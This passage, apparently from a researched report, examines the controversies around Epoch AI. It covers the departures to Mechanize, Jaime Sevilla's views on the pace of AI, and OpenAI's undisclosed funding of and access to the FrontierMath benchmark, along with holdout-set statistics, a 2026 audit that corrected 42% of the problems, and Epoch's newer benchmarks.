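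Some critics suspected that Mechanize would also use benchmarks or data that donors had paid for. Barnett denied this, saying that the company was new and separately funded, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of anything from his earlier jobs. One critic thought the word "meaningful" could be interpreted loosely. Another made the narrower complaint that what Barnett had learned about AI trends at Epoch must have helped him decide that such a company was worth starting. That is plausible, but it would be true of almost any researcher who goes into business.

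A better argument was about future grants. Forecasting benefits from disagreement, so a funder that worries about AI should be willing to pay researchers who don't. If some of those researchers use their experience and reputation to speed AI up, funders may start to fund only people who share their fears, and the forecasts will get worse. On this view, Mechanize's founders damaged trust that other researchers relied on, even if they had broken no promise.

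One commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent money or pass it on. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, so it could have been spending money from donors who would not have given if they had known how its views would change. The commenter compared this with a progressive campaign group that turns moderate and keeps spending progressives' donations, but thought Epoch had changed less than that and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Another participant wondered whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had decided to focus on AI, would then owe refunds too.

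Epoch may have had more than $4 million in hand or on its way at the end of 2024, four months before the departures. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025) shows that it still held $1,364,883 of restricted money for Epoch at that point. It had also awarded $3,080,000 to Epoch's new corporation, according to Siviq's summary of the sponsor's tax return. The corporation's own return suggests that only about $80,000 of that award had arrived by the end of the year. The accounts do not show which donors the money came from.

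Defenders answered that Epoch had never promised to be a safety organisation. It studied where AI was going, they said, and people who took it for an ally in slowing AI down were responsible for their own mistake. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for years, so he could hardly have deceived anyone. An AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind described the relationship as a fair trade between parties whose values only partly overlapped, in which the funders got good research and the researchers got skills and a reputation. Others doubted that one more start-up would speed up AI much.

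Barnett also denied that taking a philanthropist's money had bound him permanently to the philanthropist's opinions. One respondent argued that an obligation could exist without being permanent, since many people would object to someone who takes substantial support from one side and soon goes to work for the other. The respondent thought Barnett had probably not broken such a rule, but did not want others to conclude that no such rule existed.

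The defenders have the better case on what donors paid for. Open Philanthropy publicly described its grants as funding for research on the pace and effects of AI, and Epoch produced that research. The descriptions included no requirement that Epoch's staff favour slower development and no restriction on their later careers. But the misunderstanding was not entirely the critics' fault. Open Philanthropy made the grants under its AI risk programme, and Epoch had at first presented its work as support for AI strategy. Epoch had also looked for donors and staff on an effective altruist forum, where readers could easily assume that it shared their concerns.

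Some supporters had seen early on that Epoch's research could speed up AI even if nobody left. On the Manifund fundraising page *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, one small donor worried that better data might intensify competition by showing companies and countries that they were falling behind. The donor gave anyway, reasoning that the data would also show the leader that it was ahead, and that AI companies already knew more than Epoch could tell them.

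### Sevilla's own views

Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but he soon became the subject of the argument because he had set out his views on social media that month. He wrote that "on net I support faster development of AI", so that people could benefit from it sooner. He worried about concentration of power and about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of on them. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, and he put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%.

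He wanted society to treat AI as a general-purpose technology that many people develop and gradually adopt. He opposed export controls and thought AI would go worse if a small group controlled it as a strategic weapon, which fits his fear of concentrated power. He also doubted that anyone would find a robust way to align AI with human goals.

Sevilla's remark about his family caused the most offence. He said that he "selfishly" wanted those close to him to benefit from AI, and that for some older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He said he would not risk their lives and those of the present generation for a small reduction in the chance of disaster. In a hypothetical case, he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then, but he would seriously consider waiting if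 it cut the risk a hundredfold. He added that he did not think people faced this choice and that it should not be his alone to make.

Critics concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction was not among his main reasons for running Epoch. Others replied that a person can care about a danger without accepting every sacrifice that would reduce it, and that someone who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 15% is hardly dismissing it. Much of the disagreement was about ethics. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live will accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, while someone who cares most about people alive today may not.

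One commenter thought that Sevilla's job required him to be impartial, just as a legislator must not favour a relative over other constituents. One objection is that Epoch can't speed up AI for Sevilla's relatives alone. But older people as a group have more to gain from speed and less to lose from risks, so favouring them could still affect a judgement about how fast AI should go.

Sevilla separated his opinions from Epoch's. He said that its staff held a range of views, which he thought improved their forecasts. He said he had helped start Epoch to get better evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He had tried to be open about this, he said, but explaining every change of mind took time. His account partly supports the critics, because donors could not have known in 2022 where his thinking would lead.

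His best evidence for the separation is that the scenario *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* both draw heavily on Epoch's data, even though he disagrees with both. If his views had distorted the basic figures, researchers who expect much faster and more dangerous change would have good reason to object. His opinions could more easily affect which questions Epoch studies and how it describes the answers.

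### What the funder did next

Epoch dates the $8.5 million grant to April 2025, the month of the departures, but does not give the day. The date alone does not show whether the funder knew about Mechanize when it approved the grant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $26.1 million, more than in all previous years combined. Of that, $22.7 million was general support.

Coefficient Giving remained Epoch's main funder despite Mechanize and Sevilla's opinions, though the amounts don't show what it thought of either. Epoch has since become more dependent on it. In October 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving gave more than ten times as much as all of Epoch's other listed donors together have given since 2022.

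## OpenAI's hidden funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems

OpenAI has probably paid Epoch far less than Coefficient Giving has, but its funding has done more harm to Epoch's reputation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns the 300 core problems, and can see the solutions to most of them. Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

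### How FrontierMath works

By late 2024 the top models scored over 90% on popular mathematics benchmarks. Epoch therefore recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write harder, unpublished problems, so that no model could have learned the answers from the web. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) requires that a computer be able to check each answer, which might be a large whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and that someone guessing without doing the mathematics have less than a 1% chance of being right. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

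Epoch expected specialists to need hours or days for a typical problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the hardest and had no idea how to solve them. But Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and only Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, consists entirely of research-level mathematics. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that some of the early problems were no harder than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any research-level problems.

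During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that outputs its answer, and gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. One problem writer found that models had solved two of his problems with valid numerical shortcuts he had not intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch has published 12 problems as samples and calculates scores on the rest. None of the six models it tested for the launch solved more than 2%.

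### From the pilot to the apology

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached a deal with OpenAI, which also gave technical help. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the deal publicly. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says it asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of a new model, o3.

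In that announcement, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, more than ten times the previous best. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper, which for the first time thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

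In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained about this on the forum LessWrong under the name "meemi". Besiroglu replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to be open, above all with the mathematicians. By 24 January Epoch had published its clarification, which described the contract:

- OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them.
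- OpenAI gets every problem statement, and every solution except those to 50 problems.
- Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.
- Epoch could not name OpenAI publicly without its consent.
- Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

The last of these terms undercuts Epoch's first explanation. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that Besiroglu had blamed the contract for the silence. The contract kept OpenAI's name secret, but it did not stop Epoch from telling contributors the fact many of them would have cared about most.

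In his June 2025 essay, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI had made the mistake of disclosing the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. This is franker than the January clarification, which expressed regret that communication had not been "systematic and transparent". If staff told those who asked, they knew that the information mattered to some contributors and still didn't volunteer it to the others.

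### Whether a holdout set existed

A holdout set consists of problems whose solutions the developer never sees, so that a tester can independently check the developer's results. Besiroglu wrote in January that OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath "with the exception of a unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set", from which readers could reasonably conclude that such a set existed.

Epoch was still developing the holdout set. Glazer pointed this out, and on 19 January bruce, who had compiled a summary of the affair for the Effective Altruism Forum, added a correction. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but he said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. A few days later, the clarification described the set as 50 problems that Epoch was "finalizing". It also disclosed that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not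 the solutions, so calling the set "unseen" was also wrong.

Besiroglu may have been describing a plan as though Epoch had already carried it out. But he gave the assurance to answer doubts about o3's score, and Epoch had no withheld solutions to check that score with when OpenAI announced it.

The safeguards Epoch eventually built protect Tier 4 better than Tiers 1–3. By Epoch's 2026 count, OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch withholds the solutions to the other 53, slightly more than the 50 promised, but OpenAI has the statements of those problems and could still pay mathematicians to solve them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, and Epoch keeps both the statements and the solutions of the other 20.

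### The complaints and the replies

Many critics objected more to the secrecy towards contributors than to the money. AI News reported that Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, had heard from six contributors who had not known about OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part. This is second-hand evidence about perhaps a tenth of the contributors, but they might understandably object. Someone worried about AI might help a nonprofit measure dangerous abilities but refuse to help a company improve them. Others might have charged a company more. Epoch accepted the criticism, apologised and said it would contact contributors individually.

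Critics also complained that OpenAI could use the benchmark in ways its rivals could not. Epoch answered that a client normally owns the work it commissions. That is fair, but Epoch had presented FrontierMath as a way to compare all companies' models. Sevilla later admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' results.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several critics wanted this agreement in writing, and the clarification does not mention it. A written agreement would have strengthened Epoch's legal position, but outsiders would have found it almost as hard to check whether OpenAI was complying.

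Even a developer that keeps such a promise can benefit from owning the test in ways that a rival with only an occasional score from Epoch cannot. The owner can test many versions of a model and keep the training methods behind those that score best. It can also study the failures, collect similar problems for training, and use the written solutions to judge whether a model's reasoning is sound.

Choosing the best version also inflates the score. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions on 250 problems, and each version had an independent 25% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would raise the best score to about 30%.

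OpenAI denied doing anything of the kind with o3. Its researcher Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". According to his statement, which bruce reproduces, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after it had chosen the version to announce. If true, this rules out both training on the problems and picking the version that scored highest on them. The denial is specific, and colleagues could have contradicted it, but no outsider could confirm it. It also covers only o1 and o3.

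Suspicion remained that o3's score of 25.2% overstated its ability. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. Meyer had asked OpenAI a similar question but had received no answer when his article appeared on 21 January.

### What Epoch found when it ran the tests

Epoch's own scores were much lower than OpenAI's headline figures. Epoch measured 11% for o3-mini, a smaller model, for which OpenAI had reported two results, one of 10% or less and one above 25%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its result for that model on 18 April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, put that result at about 10%, below the 15–19% for OpenAI's new o4-mini.

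Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have had better software for running the model with tools, and it may have let the model compute for longer on each problem. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The different problems cannot easily explain the whole gap for o3. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the larger set included all 45 of those and o3 had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 15.5%.

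Differences in computing time and in the model probably account for much of the rest. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. On a different reasoning benchmark, run by ARC Prize, the December version of o3 scored 76%, and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits on computation. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was a different model from the one it had shown in December.

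The lower result shows that customers did not get the performance OpenAI had advertised, but it does not prove that OpenAI cheated. Epoch tested a different model in April, so its result could not confirm or refute the December claim.

### What the held-out problems can reveal

If a model scores much higher on problems whose solutions its developer has than on held-out ones, the developer has probably benefited from its access. But the held-out set has only 50 problems, which makes the comparison imprecise. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error on that set, a measure of how much luck typically moves the score, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. On the other 250 problems it is under 3 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so a statistician would usually rule out chance only if the difference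 reached about 13 points. If OpenAI's access raised a model's score by 5 points, the comparison would probably not detect it.

Epoch has reported the comparison for several later OpenAI models:

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved among held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
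| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the GPT-5 Pro figures, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro. In Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI had access to, as critics feared, but the gap is well within the range of chance. In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, and Epoch AI took the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

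That is reasonable, but luck would produce a gap as wide as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems in Tier 4 are probably easier, which could hide a modest advantage from OpenAI's access to the others. Testing rival companies' models on the same two groups of problems would help separate the effect of access from that of difficulty. If access had helped, OpenAI's models would compare better with their rivals on the 28 problems it has than on the held-out ones.

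### The audit of 2026

A bigger flaw turned out to have nothing to do with OpenAI's access. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the flagged problems, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
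|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| **Total** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **338** |

Epoch had changed or dropped 147 problems, or 42%. This was more than eight times the error rate it had estimated at launch, although expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 57% of the problems across all their runs, and it estimated that more attempts would not take them past 70%. Errors in the benchmark probably account for part of that limit, since a model cannot earn a point by correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong.

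Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, both records at the time. The stable ranking is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, because a model that had memorised the old solutions would have repeated their mistakes and fallen relative to other models when Epoch fixed them.

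Epoch disclosed its audit work for OpenAI in its client list, but not on the FrontierMath page, where most people would look for it. That page describes the corrections to the benchmark and states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. The conflict of interest statement on the 2024 launch post is also rather careless, with the placeholder "XX-XX-25" where it should give the date of the benchmark version that OpenAI can see.

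### Benchmarks without secret answers

Epoch's newer mathematics benchmarks avoid the access problem by using questions that nobody has answered. The solutions to FrontierMath: Open Problems, which grew to 50 problems in July 2026, are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can test a proposed grid, but nobody had found a valid one when Epoch set the problem. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and the company's model Claude, and Epoch provisionally credited it to AI.

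This method does not suit most research mathematics, which requires a proof rather than an object. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems cannot be solved in the required form. Epoch AI removed two other problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions.

Schmidt Sciences supported Open Problems, and Epoch alone owns it. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone, though OpenAI was the only buyer it had reported by autumn 2026. OpenAI can therefore check as many attempts as it likes in private, which could help it develop models. But its rivals can buy the same access, and the verifiers contain no solutions to memorise. This arrangement fits Sevilla's promises in June 2025 that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access and name the funders at release.

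FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September 2026, has no secret part: its 68 conjectures and its testing code are public. The conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a model to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Solutions will also become public, and later models may learn them, so Epoch can leave out problems solved before a model's training ended, which may soon shrink the benchmark. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

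In the first official test, each model had $300 and 72 hours for each problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. OpenAI, a client of Epoch, had not published prices for Astra, so Epoch calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which gave it almost twice the intended budget. When the real prices came out, Epoch removed a third solution from Astra's official score because it had cost $405, over the $300 limit. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five.

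Epoch AI has disclosed less about the funding of FrontierMath Erdős. Neither Adamczewski and Bloom's paper nor Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names a funder. Epoch may have paid from its general funds, in which case it had no sponsor to disclose. But the attempts with Astra used more than $220,000 of computing, and Epoch did not say whether OpenAI had charged for it. By contrast, when Epoch tested Grok 4 in 2025, it disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, and it still published the model's score of 2% on Tier 4.

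Epoch has mostly kept its promise to disclose industry sponsorship, as far as the public record shows. Its promise to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work is harder to check, because only the contributors know what Epoch told them.
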